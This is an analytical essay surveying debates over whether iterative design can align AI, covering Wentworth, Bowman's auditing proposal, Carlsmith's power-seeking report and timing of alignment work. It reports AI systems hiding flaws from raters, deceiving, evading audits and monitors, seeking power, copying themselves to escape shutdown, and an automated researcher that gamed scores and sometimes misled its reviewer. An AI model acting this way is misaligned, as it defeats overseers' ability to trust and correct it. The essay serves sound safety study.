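Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about how this process could fail. Wentworth mentions fast takeoff and deliberate deception, but spends most of the essay on failures that require neither.

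One is training a system to hide its problems. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so customers still suffer from problems the executive can no longer see. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they like, has the same flaw. It rewards a model for being good, but also for making mistakes the raters don't notice. The model doesn't need to be clever or have a plan for this to happen.

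People may also not know what to check. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house. The design works, and he shares it online. He never thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, and testing the generator wouldn't have led him to ask. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory trial couldn't show what decades of use would do to people.

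Wentworth considers the objection that people in companies hide problems from their managers all the time and humanity has survived. He replies that with 20th-century technology, it was hard to wipe out humanity even by accident. So in his account, hidden problems are dangerous only when combined with a technology powerful enough to make a single mistake irreversible.

His essay is mainly about where researchers should put their effort. If trial and error works, people will probably survive anyway, so he would concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. That can be good advice even if those cases are unlikely, so it isn't evidence of how likely they are.

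In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the alignment researcher Max Harms tried to estimate the chance that an extremely careful team could start with a roughly human-level AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it accepts correction reliably. He guessed a 25% chance that a sudden jump in ability would ruin the project, a 50% chance that deception and hidden problems would, and a 70% chance that confusion about the team's goal would. If these risks are independent, the team has about an 11% chance of success (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the same projects tended to suffer from all three problems, the chance could be as high as 30%. Harms called this thinking out loud.

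Wentworth thought even that too hopeful. He replied that training selects for a model's outputs, so it can't select directly for how the model thinks. A model that people reward for searching its own mind for bad intentions may learn only to produce text that sounds like such a search. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding directly either, but a student who keeps passing new and harder tests probably understands algebra. Wentworth answered that people who rely on indirect measures like this usually turn out to be measuring something else. Harms is right that tests provide some evidence. But a misaligned AI has much more reason to fake good intentions than an algebra student has to fake understanding, so passing the same number of tests should persuade us less in the AI's case.

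### Does gradual progress allow more attempts?

Clara Collier made the best-known objection to the one-attempt argument in *More Was Possible*, her review of the book for Asterisk magazine in September 2025. She argues that if AI improves continuously, even fairly quickly, people will have more than one shot. The claim that they will have only one assumes, in her view, that today's systems are so different from a superintelligence that we can learn nothing about it by studying them. She thinks only a fast takeoff would make that plausible, and that the book hardly defends one. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she was not convinced.

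Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the AI in the book's own disaster story can't improve itself much until after it has disempowered humanity. He then compares superintelligence to an asteroid found too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. The engineers have rockets and a lot of relevant experience, but if they miss, everyone dies. Harms agrees that slow progress would help and that researchers would learn something from failures with weaker AIs. But he regards those failures as practice on easier problems, because a system that tries to take over and fails doesn't give anyone experience with one that could succeed.

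Barak makes a more detailed version of Collier's objection. The book's supplement compares the problem to judging a colleague, Bob, by how he behaves as the pretend dictator of a town, and then making him the real dictator of a country. Barak answers that there will be many generations of Bobs. The early ones will do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and each will have real responsibilities. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else. He expects increasingly large failures along the way, and if people ignore these, they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

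Yudkowsky replied that the gap separates failures people can observe and learn from, on one side, from a failure that kills the observer, on the other. Moving smoothly across it doesn't remove the need for methods that work on both sides. Another commenter described how the observable failures might stop before AIs were able to take over. Suppose AIs can reliably hide their intentions from level 50 on some scale of ability, and could take over from level 80. Researchers could then study misaligned AIs only up to level 50, and the ones they caught would be bad at hiding. Between 50 and 80, aligned and misaligned systems would look the same. If reliable hiding came only at level 90, researchers would see misbehaviour up to level 80 and could learn a great deal from it.

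So the dispute depends mostly on which ability comes first. A misaligned AI might also try to take over before it was ready. For example, it might gamble on a 10% chance of success now if it expected a more powerful rival next year. A failed attempt would be a very clear warning.

Harms is right that even if progress is gradual, there will be a first system that could win, if anyone ever builds one. Collier and Barak are right that this alone doesn't make failure likely. How well methods carry over from weaker systems is an empirical question that the examples of the asteroid and Bob can't settle. The near-certainty in the book's title needs much more evidence than the one-attempt argument provides. A review in Lawfare also judged the thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows what will happen before the first superhuman system is built.

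Some researchers have become more optimistic as they have watched AI develop in steps. In January 2026, according to Transformer, David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards along with their models. But he also says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. All the experience so far comes from before AI is powerful enough to cause a failure that society couldn't correct.

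### Bowman's bumpers

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposes a way to rely on trial and error while keeping the errors from becoming irreversible. He compares it to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. A laboratory trains a model as well as it can, then audits it with many largely independent methods, including examining its internal workings and having testers try to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, researchers look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Once a model passes, the laboratory releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it, and any serious warning restarts the process.

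Bowman is betting that the laboratory will stop seeing warning signs after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model that shows none is very likely to be aligned. He thinks half a dozen good methods would be enough for early AGI, because a model no better than human experts could hardly evade all of them at once.

He acknowledges that each round of retraining weakens the tests, because a laboratory that keeps retraining until a model passes may end up with one that is good at passing them. He thinks excellent versions of all his methods together might survive thousands of rounds, while two or three methods alone might fail after a handful.

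Passing the tests is also weaker evidence that a model is aligned if alignment is hard to achieve. Suppose all aligned models pass, along with 5% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, about 5% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred does, 83% of those that pass will be misaligned, even though the tests are just as good. The laboratory would need about two attempts on average to get a pass in the first case and 17 in the second, which would give it some indication of which case it was in. But it would have to treat a long run of failures as a reason to distrust the model that finally passed, when competitors might be about to release their own.

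Bowman admits other limits. Warning signs will often be ambiguous, because an honest mistake can look like a deliberate one. Each retraining might be slow and expensive, so the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. If testers deliberately build a misaligned model and the audits catch it, this is only weak evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways. Once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning about safety, it may find ways around the audits that no human tester would have thought of. Bowman expects both of his assumptions to start failing at that point, and he hopes that trustworthy early AGI will by then be doing much of the research needed for its successors.

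For early AGI, the proposal is a serious answer to the one-attempt argument because it aims to catch misalignment while people can still undo it, but for superintelligence it mostly postpones the problem. Adler considers a similar idea, in which developers detect a bad system and switch it off before it can escape, and points out that the detection scheme would have to work on the first try that matters. He is torn, because extra safeguards should make a system more robust, but he wouldn't want to bet on them when the stakes are so high. The audits can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a laboratory needs to contain a model securely before testing whether it is safe.

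### What the argument needs

The one-attempt argument depends on two conditions. First, the failure must be irreversible, with a misaligned system able to defeat any attempt to stop it. If other systems and institutions could still contain it, people could learn from the failure as they do from a plane crash. Second, testing must be too poor for developers to detect the misalignment in advance. If tests on weaker models reliably predicted how stronger ones would behave, developers could find the fault before it caused the failure.

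A fast takeoff makes both conditions more likely, because it gives researchers fewer intermediate systems to study and everyone else less time to react. But both conditions can also hold without one. The ten-year takeoff imagined earlier left time for 120 one-month responses, but people could use none of them against a misaligned system that passed every test until it was too powerful to stop.

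## Whether urgency depends on when AGI arrives

The computer scientist Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars", meaning that the problem is too far off to deserve attention now. Stuart Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start work on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time they needed. So the right time to start on a serious problem depends on how long the preparations take as well as on when the problem arrives.

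Russell, also a computer scientist, thinks the Mars comparison is misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He considers AI development more like a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe.

In the asteroid example, the collision is coming and engineers can do something useful about it decades ahead. Ng could dispute that either is true of AI. The example shows that some distant dangers can't wait, but whether alignment can wait depends on how long the work will take and how that changes in the meantime.

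### The chance that AGI comes first

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 40 years, and solving alignment takes 15 years of serious work. If that work starts now, the chance that AGI arrives before the solution is ready is 15/40, or 37.5%. If it starts in ten years, the solution is ready in year 25 and the chance rises to 25/40, or 62.5%. Each year of waiting adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance.

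This is the probability that people would have to rely on finishing the alignment work after AGI arrived. They might succeed if takeoff were slow and they could still correct a misaligned system, so it is not the probability of a catastrophe.

Waiting may also make the work quicker. Call the lead time L₀ if work starts now and L₁ if it starts after a wait of w years. The solution is then ready in year w + L₁ instead of year L₀, so waiting breaks even only if:

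w + L₁ = L₀

To avoid delaying the solution, each year of waiting has to take at least one year off the lead time. In the example, a ten-year wait causes no delay if the work then takes five years instead of 15. If the work takes eight years, which is still a big improvement, the solution is ready in year 18 and the probability that AGI comes first is 45%.

This rule holds for any forecast of AGI, because finishing earlier never makes it more likely that AGI comes first. The forecast only determines how much a delay raises that probability. If AGI were equally likely in each of the next 100 years, the two probabilities would be 15% and 25%, and each year of delay would add one percentage point instead of 2.5.

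Waiting can be risky even if AGI is known to be distant, because the lead time may be uncertain. The donor described earlier, with 30 years until AGI and a 15-year lead time, could safely wait 15 years if both numbers were certain. But if there is a one-in-three chance that the lead time is really 25 years, waiting more than five years carries a one-in-three chance of finishing too late. Russell makes the same point with his asteroid example.

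An earlier arrival date makes short projects more urgent, but it can make long ones pointless unless something speeds them up. If AGI is certain to arrive within ten years, a 15-year project will be late whenever it starts, so starting it today doesn't improve its chance of finishing before AGI. A three-year project started today has a 30% chance of being late, again assuming that each year is equally likely, and each year of delay adds ten percentage points.

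### Work that money can't speed up

Hanson's argument for saving relies on a larger fund buying more research later. The extra money helps with work that many people can do at once, such as checking a thousand test cases. But some work has to happen in order, and extra people can't start the later stages until the earlier ones are finished. Researchers can't test a remedy until someone has found the fault, and regulators can't sensibly require a test until researchers know it works.

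Suppose ten of the 15 years consist of steps like these, and the other five shrink in proportion to the number of researchers. Ten times as many researchers would cut the lead time to 10.5 years. Unlimited money would cut it to ten, so no fund could make up for a wait of more than five years. The donor who invested for 30 years and ended up with 4.3 times as much would shorten the work by less than four years, even if researchers' pay had not risen.

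Nobody knows how much alignment work has to be done in sequence. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this effect "serial depth" and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. He was less sure of this effect than of any other he considered, because the business examples he knew seemed to require a head start of a couple of years at most. If alignment is similar, saved money can make up for much more of the delay, at least in research. Adoption may be slower, since companies have to rebuild their products and legislatures have to pass laws.

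### What waiting does to the lead time

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is expensive and slow. He mentioned an early British commission on the motor car that thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. The commissioners could hardly have planned for suburbs and traffic jams, and by the time these appeared, whole cities depended on cars.

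For alignment, the dilemma means that waiting can shorten research but lengthen adoption. Suppose research would take ten years today and adoption another five. After a ten-year wait, researchers know more and need only four years, but hospitals, armies and banks have by then built their work around AI systems that are hard to replace, so adoption takes eight. The lead time has fallen from 15 years to 12, but the solution is ready in year 22 instead of year 15. These numbers are invented, but even a large gain in knowledge could easily save less time than the delay adds.

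Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies they could still change easily after finding a mistake, rather than try harder to predict a technology's effects. His view is close to the case for fixing problems as they appear, except that somebody has to protect the ability to make changes before it is needed.

Ord agrees with much of Hanson's case for delay. He says people are nearsighted about time, and imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might discover that a different risk was more important, that she should have worked on policy, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

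But he thought that correcting a field's direction, learning skills and recruiting people are better done early, because the benefits last longer. He guessed that one early hour of recruiting could well yield a hundred hours of work later, though by the reasoning above, those extra hours shorten only the part of the work that people can do in parallel. He also made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or persuades other academics to take it seriously. In 2014 he advised emphasising direction and growth for about a decade, then turning increasingly to specific risks.

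He was right that researchers in 2014 couldn't have studied the systems that now matter, since large language models didn't exist. But he advised a decade of preparation, not inaction, and his advice depended on a forecast. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among a group of leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. The decade for preparation has now passed, and most current forecasts leave less time than he assumed, so the same reasoning favours much more specific research today.

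### Alignment research done by AI

The best reason to expect the lead time to fall is that AI may do much of the alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether AI models could speed up this research as they already speed up the development of their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models.

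| Failure | What the small model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to what a user believes instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised by a trick |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows is false when under pressure |
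| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, chose a method, trained the small model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The copies could read one another's results but were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers. Another copy of Claude checked their code before it ran.

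Each method was scored by the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. If a model behaved well in 60% of tests before training and 90% afterwards, the method had closed three quarters of the gap. To score above zero, a method had to improve results on all of the three to five benchmarks. The researchers then tried the best methods on a benchmark that Claude had never seen.

Claude found methods that worked for all ten failures. The methods also improved behaviour on the unseen benchmarks and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas on seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours each. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, while the participants were paid $150.

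The contest was quite uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. In a chart on deception in Anthropic's summary, Claude closes 85% of the gap and people close 20%, but the 20% is an average of six researchers' proposals. Claude did 20% better than the best human proposal.

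In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The trained model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is more relevant because people may one day need to use trusted AI to align more capable AI. But the two models differed very little in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one general index.

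The search for a remedy seems to have shrunk to a few days for failures that people can already measure. But the search is only one part of the lead time, because people first had to notice each failure, define it and build good benchmarks for it. When Claude worked with only one benchmark, its methods didn't generalise. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Their checks for lost ability were loose, and the small models followed instructions somewhat less well after each of the ten winning methods.

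Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system that passes the available tests until it is too powerful to stop. No benchmark measures that directly, so an automated researcher would have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also worry that some harder failures will show up only after AI has worked on a task for days. Each experiment would then take much longer, and alignment might improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, where it is easier to tell whether a change has helped. Claude also cheated in 2.4% of its attempts. In most of these it just retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it tried to mislead the reviewer.

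The case for waiting also depends on when AI can help with alignment research. AI that can do the hardest alignment research will probably appear at about the same time as AI that can do most other AI research. If takeoff is slow, automated researchers might have years to finish the work, but if it takes weeks, they might have to do all the remaining sequential work in that time, starting from whatever people had prepared.

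*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that even if AGI is near, theoretical work that people couldn't finish for decades is worth continuing. A half-developed theory could show an automated researcher where to look, and without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. Another researcher, Charbel-Raphaël, replied that short timelines probably still reduce the value of such work by a factor of ten, since the same hours could go into making current systems safer. He added that a flawed theory might send the AI in the wrong direction.

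Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and another 30 without them, and the human ideas made no clear difference. This is slight evidence against Nesov's view, but Claude could quickly tell from benchmarks whether a method was working. Theoretical research has no such benchmarks, so human guidance may help more there.

### Which arrival dates to plan for

People who expect AGI soon sometimes argue that everyone should concentrate on that possibility, because fewer people have prepared for it and an AI takeover is more likely if it happens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this. The research group compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defines the "leverage" of each as how much good a given effort would do if that future came about, leaving aside how likely that future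 is.

If AGI arrives later, people have more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. Forethought also expects a later takeoff to be slower. For example, if AI is difficult to improve, that would delay full automation and slow progress afterward. The link between timing and speed is a guess, and a late takeoff could still be fast.

Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two Forethought researchers tried to estimate how well it would go, considering the risks of dictatorship, war, engineered pandemics and bad values among those in power. Both put the value of the future highest if automation comes in 2035, 29% and 54% higher than if it comes in 2027. They rated 2027 lower mainly because a very small group might seize power, and 2045 lower mainly because China would have more influence.

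On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger reduction, so they should focus on early dates. It thinks funders should plan for dates nearer 2035, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well, and that people trying to improve the future in other ways should plan for still later dates.

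The estimates are very rough, and Forethought admits that its researchers might have ranked the dates differently on another day. A strong belief about timelines could also outweigh them. Someone who thinks AGI is twice as likely to arrive in 2027 as in 2035 should favour 2027, even if each unit of effort does 54% more good in the 2035 case. The method is more useful than the estimates. It multiplies the probability of each date by what can be achieved if AGI arrives then.

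Some people go further and say the exact date hardly matters if AGI will probably arrive within the lifetime of people alive today. That is a reasonable argument for starting work, but people still need to estimate the date to decide what work to do. In Forethought's own examples, recruiting school pupils makes little sense if AI research will be automated in 2027, but it could be very useful if that happens in 2045. The same goes for supporting candidates for minor political offices, who may take many years to reach important ones. Detailed plans for using existing safety methods, by contrast, are most valuable if little time remains.

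### What AI researchers think

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest AI Impacts survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. The survey was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. As a group, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, 18 years after the survey. Support for more safety work was therefore wide among researchers who typically did not expect such machines especially soon. However, only 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

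Researchers can support more safety research without considering alignment the best use of their time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Of those asked about alignment, 41% called it a very important problem, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Some may have agreed with Ng that it is too early to work on alignment, while others may have thought the problem too hard to make progress on.

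The respondents' dates also depended heavily on the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, they gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2042 and that machines could automate every occupation by 2098. With a 15-year lead time, someone planning for the even-odds date would start work in 2027 based on the first answer and in 2083 based on the second. Either way, they would be accepting an even chance of finishing too late.

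## Why gradual progress might still escape correction

In 2017 Hanson wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI risk now. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, drafted a reply that August and published it in 2019. He gave four reasons for thinking alignment was urgent even if no project ever raced ahead of the rest.

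One reason is that people may not be able to keep what they own. Dai doubted that property rights would survive a large gap in ability between AIs and human owners. If they don't, people may be unable to live comfortably off their investments while AIs do most of the work, as someone who rejects foom might expect. It would then matter little whether the AIs came from one project or many.

Dai also expected alignment to be expensive, both in designing a system and in running it. If misaligned systems reach the market first, aligned ones may never catch up.

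His next reason applies even if property is secure. AIs could gradually come to control most of the economy, at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people. To use invented figures, suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 30% a year while people's grow by 3%. AIs would own about 9% after ten years, just over half after 20 and about 92% after 30, without any theft or sudden jump. People would be more than twice as rich by then, so many of them might not notice a problem until they had very little say over what happened next.

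Finally, Dai worried that a superintelligent AI could probably change what people believe and value, and he didn't know how he would protect his own mind without help from an equally capable AI.

All four reasons assume that developers will deploy misaligned AI on a large scale. One commenter objected that an uncontrollable AI is useless, so developers will have to make their systems controllable. But the commenter also thought that giving an AI the right values was a separate and probably much harder problem. A company could therefore sell an AI that follows instructions well enough to be useful before anyone had solved the problem of values, which was the one Dai had in mind.

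Hanson replied in the comments, arguing for saving resources until later. Dai answered that stopping alignment work today wouldn't create more researchers in the future, and that money saved now would join a pool already large by then, when qualified people would still be scarce. Dai also thought the safest approaches might depend on philosophical problems that take a century to solve, in which case a clear ten-year warning would come far too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much.

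In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson relied mostly on progress being gradual, but when arguing with Dai he relied on AGI being far off. He wrote that it "isn't remotely close" and didn't believe people who thought they saw signs of it. Dai quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within 20. Hanson called these predictions crazy and said he would happily bet against them. His reply addresses timelines but doesn't explain how people would correct a gradual loss of control once it had begun.

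### Fixing a symptom or fixing the cause

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the large charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examined the same possibility in much more detail. He considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. If such a system has the wrong objectives, it may try to gain power that nobody meant it to have.

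The chapter "Correction" covers what happens after somebody has deployed a system like that. Some failures are easy to correct. For example, a laboratory might notice that its AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shut the AI down. An AI that has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world would be much harder to get rid of.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion or one group being far ahead of everyone else, though he thinks each would affect the risk. He also distinguishes rapid progress from progress that exceeds past trends, since AI could improve very quickly and still follow those trends.

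Gradual progress should at least produce more warning shots, since weaker systems are worse at predicting when they will get caught. Carlsmith would like these to come early, but he thinks it is too optimistic to rely on them, partly because people can recognise a problem without solving it.

In his example, a model tells 100 lies a week and its developers can detect 60 of them. They penalise it for every lie they detect, and after a while they detect none. The model may have become honest, or the training may have taught it which lies they can detect, so that it still tells the other 40. The developers see the same result in both cases, but they have corrected the failure only if the model is honest. To tell the difference, they would need a method of detecting lies that they had not used in training.

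Warning shots may also become rarer simply because AI gets better at hiding its intentions, as in the earlier example of levels 50 and 80. Developers might then conclude that their earlier fixes had worked, or that the earlier failures were stupid mistakes. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that the period of obvious misbehaviour could be very short even if AI progresses slowly overall. A system needs much the same understanding to see what it could gain from power as to see what it could lose by getting caught, so it might begin to see both at almost the same time.

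Even a clear warning might not stop everyone. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits that the harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. Far fewer organisations can train a leading AI model than can burn coal, too. For these reasons, coordinating on AI is probably easier than coordinating on climate change.

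Carlsmith doesn't think failure is inevitable. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, legislatures might pass laws and countries might sign agreements. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps more than was wise, and countries have mostly held back from human cloning. (The Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in 2026 have begun to test how well this works for AI, as a later section describes.)

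These responses are less likely to last if aligned systems are more expensive or less capable than others, a disadvantage researchers call the "alignment tax". If an aligned system costs 30% more to run, a careful company will lose customers to a careless one unless the rules bind both. The same disadvantage would handicap anyone who used aligned AI to defend against misaligned AI. So Carlsmith expects an adequate response to require progress on at least one underlying cause: the difficulty of alignment, the strong incentives to deploy AI anyway, or the number of organisations able to take the risk.

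### How much depends on correction

Carlsmith gave a rough probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. He also published a group of superforecasters' answers to the same questions in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (last updated in May 2023).

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Superforecasters |
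|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
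| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was therefore about 5%. The fifth premise is about a failure of correction, since it concerns whether people could still recover after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage. Correction also affects the fourth premise, which he doubted partly because people might respond well to earlier warning shots.

Only the first premise is about when the technology arrives. If these systems were certain to be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's total would rise from about 5% to 8%. If correction were certain to fail after the trillion-dollar damage, the total would rise to about 13%. If correction were certain to succeed, this route to catastrophe would disappear. By his figures, the risk depends more on correction than on whether the systems arrive by 2070.

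The superforecasters put the overall risk at 1%, although they thought all of the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did. Multiplying their answers gives about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage, not far below his 14%. But they gave only a 5% chance that people would then lose power for good, compared with his 40%. They also doubted that losing power would be an existential catastrophe, though whether it would be is partly an ethical question.

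Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He didn't find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he noted that their record on questions about the distant future is less proven. Other reviewers of his report disagreed even more about the fifth premise. Kokotajlo put it at 95% and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.5%. When informed people disagree this much about one premise, the overall estimate shouldn't carry much weight. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the six premises produced overall estimates from about 1% to 40%.

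He has since become more worried. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that there was a "double-digit" probability that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He expected that, without a lot of luck, people would have to rely on AI to make rapid scientific progress in a field where nobody can learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. He didn't give new figures for the six premises, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from doubts about correction.

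### Would rival AIs keep each other in check?

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on the report. One reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, gave the fifth premise a 20% probability, half of Carlsmith's figure, mainly because he expected competition to restrain misaligned AI (*Alignment report reviewer questions*, 2021). He saw human society as a collection of badly behaved individuals, groups and nations that keep each other in check.

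He described China as an agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, which probably seeks power and which many people consider downright evil. China worried him, but he thought competition usually works very well against powers like it. He also thought society manages to direct Amazon mostly towards useful ends, even though Amazon has enormous power and doesn't share all of society's goals. This is close to Hanson's argument about firms and armies.

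Aschenbrenner expected a misaligned AI to appear in a world already full of other AIs, including specialised systems for defending computer networks. He didn't think it would be very hard to tell one system to fight another. He also found it implausible that many different systems would fail in the same way and then work together. The American military's AI, for example, would have instructions to resist the Chinese military's AI, and the two would join forces only if something went extremely wrong. He concluded that a takeover would require either foom or a long deception by many AIs at once.

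Carlsmith replied that he was worried that misaligned AIs in general would become much more capable than people, even counting whatever tools people could control. He was not assuming that any single AI would take over. Humans compete with each other and no one person rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a whole. He imagined several powerful AIs, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might be so evenly matched that none could defeat the others. But if people could no longer compete with any of them, the balance of power among the AIs would not protect people.

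He also thought that many systems could fail together without conspiring. If nobody knows how to align this kind of AI, everyone who builds it will build a misaligned one. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that agents from one developer can fail together, though we can infer little from it about AIs from rival companies.

Carlsmith also did not think it would be easy to make one misaligned AI fight another. The first AI's owners would have to control what it did whenever it had an opportunity to seize power, which is nearly the same problem as aligning it. They would also want it to win, so they would be tempted to give it more resources and freedom. But in a slower takeoff he expected complicated bargaining between people and various AIs rather than a united front against humanity, which he found somewhat comforting.

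Carlsmith saw two ways for people to remain competitive with misaligned AIs. They could try to build aligned AIs that are just as capable, which would be a lasting solution if it worked. Otherwise they would have to rely on other advantages, such as specialised tools, good computer security, existing armies and control of computing power. Carlsmith regarded these as a temporary fix at best, because AI would keep improving. The two men also disagreed about whether governments could cut off a rogue system's computing power, which a later section covers.

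A balance among AIs would protect people only if some of the AIs reliably acted on people's behalf, or if people kept something that the AIs needed. The second condition holds for China, which depends on workers and soldiers, and for Amazon, which depends on customers. It also holds for the governments and companies that restrain them. Besides showing that rivals will exist, Aschenbrenner would need to show that at least one of these conditions would hold for AIs and would continue to hold as they improved.

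Carlsmith would need to show that misalignment would be common among systems from different developers, and that aligned or more limited AIs couldn't keep up with them. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't establish either point, because chimpanzees never designed or trained humans, whereas people choose how to build AI and what to let it do. Carlsmith acknowledges this difference in his report. He is right that competition among the strong doesn't necessarily protect the weak, which answers Aschenbrenner's general argument but doesn't show that people will be weak.

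### Losing influence without a takeover

Christiano, whose forecast Hanson had rejected, described two ways people could lose control in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In one, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anybody safer, and a company might increase its profits without creating anything of value. Because the official figures keep improving, people see little reason to intervene, and they slowly lose the ability to steer society towards what they actually want.

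Christiano also describes a possible future with AIs that seek influence. Such an AI has a reason to perform well in training, because that gets it deployed, so training might favour it by accident. Many of these AIs could hold important roles in the economy for years without causing trouble. Then a war or a natural disaster might make some of them fail, and those failures could set off others. People would struggle to restore order because they would depend on the same kind of AI to do it.

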